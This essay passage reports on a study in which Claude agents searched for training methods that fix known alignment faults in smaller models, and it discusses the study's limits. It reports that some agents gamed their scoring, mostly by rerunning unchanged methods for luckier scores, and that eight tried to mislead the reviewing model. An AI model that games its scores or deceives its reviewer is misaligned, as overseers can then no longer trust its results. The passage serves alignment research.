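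*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can already do some of this work. In the study, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information, in small open models. For each fault, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods trained the small model on text it had written itself.

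A method scored well only if it improved the model's results on all three to five tests of the fault without clearly damaging its general ability. The researchers kept a further test hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better on that hidden test than the untrained model. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned on only one of the tests did not generalise.

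Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

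One trial came close to the cycle that Christiano and Dearnaley have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The trial also had only one round, so it didn't test whether errors would keep shrinking if the improved model trained another.

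The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The agents in Anthropic's April study had also exploited their scoring, and Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more determined to get a high score could behave worse.

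People had already identified all ten faults and written tests for them. The study therefore supports the hope that AI can reduce the errors people can see, but it didn't test errors that people share with their models. A language model graded the answers on some of the tests, so any mistake it shared with the model in training would have counted as good behaviour. Researchers could check whether agents notice shared faults by giving the agents and the model they train the same hidden fault, leaving it out of the tests, and seeing whether the agents ever report it.

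Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which had weakened good behaviour in the experiment with crews and voyages. The agents could try hundreds of ideas only because each took half an hour. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so testing a single remedy would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that capability could improve faster than alignment because it is usually easier to measure.
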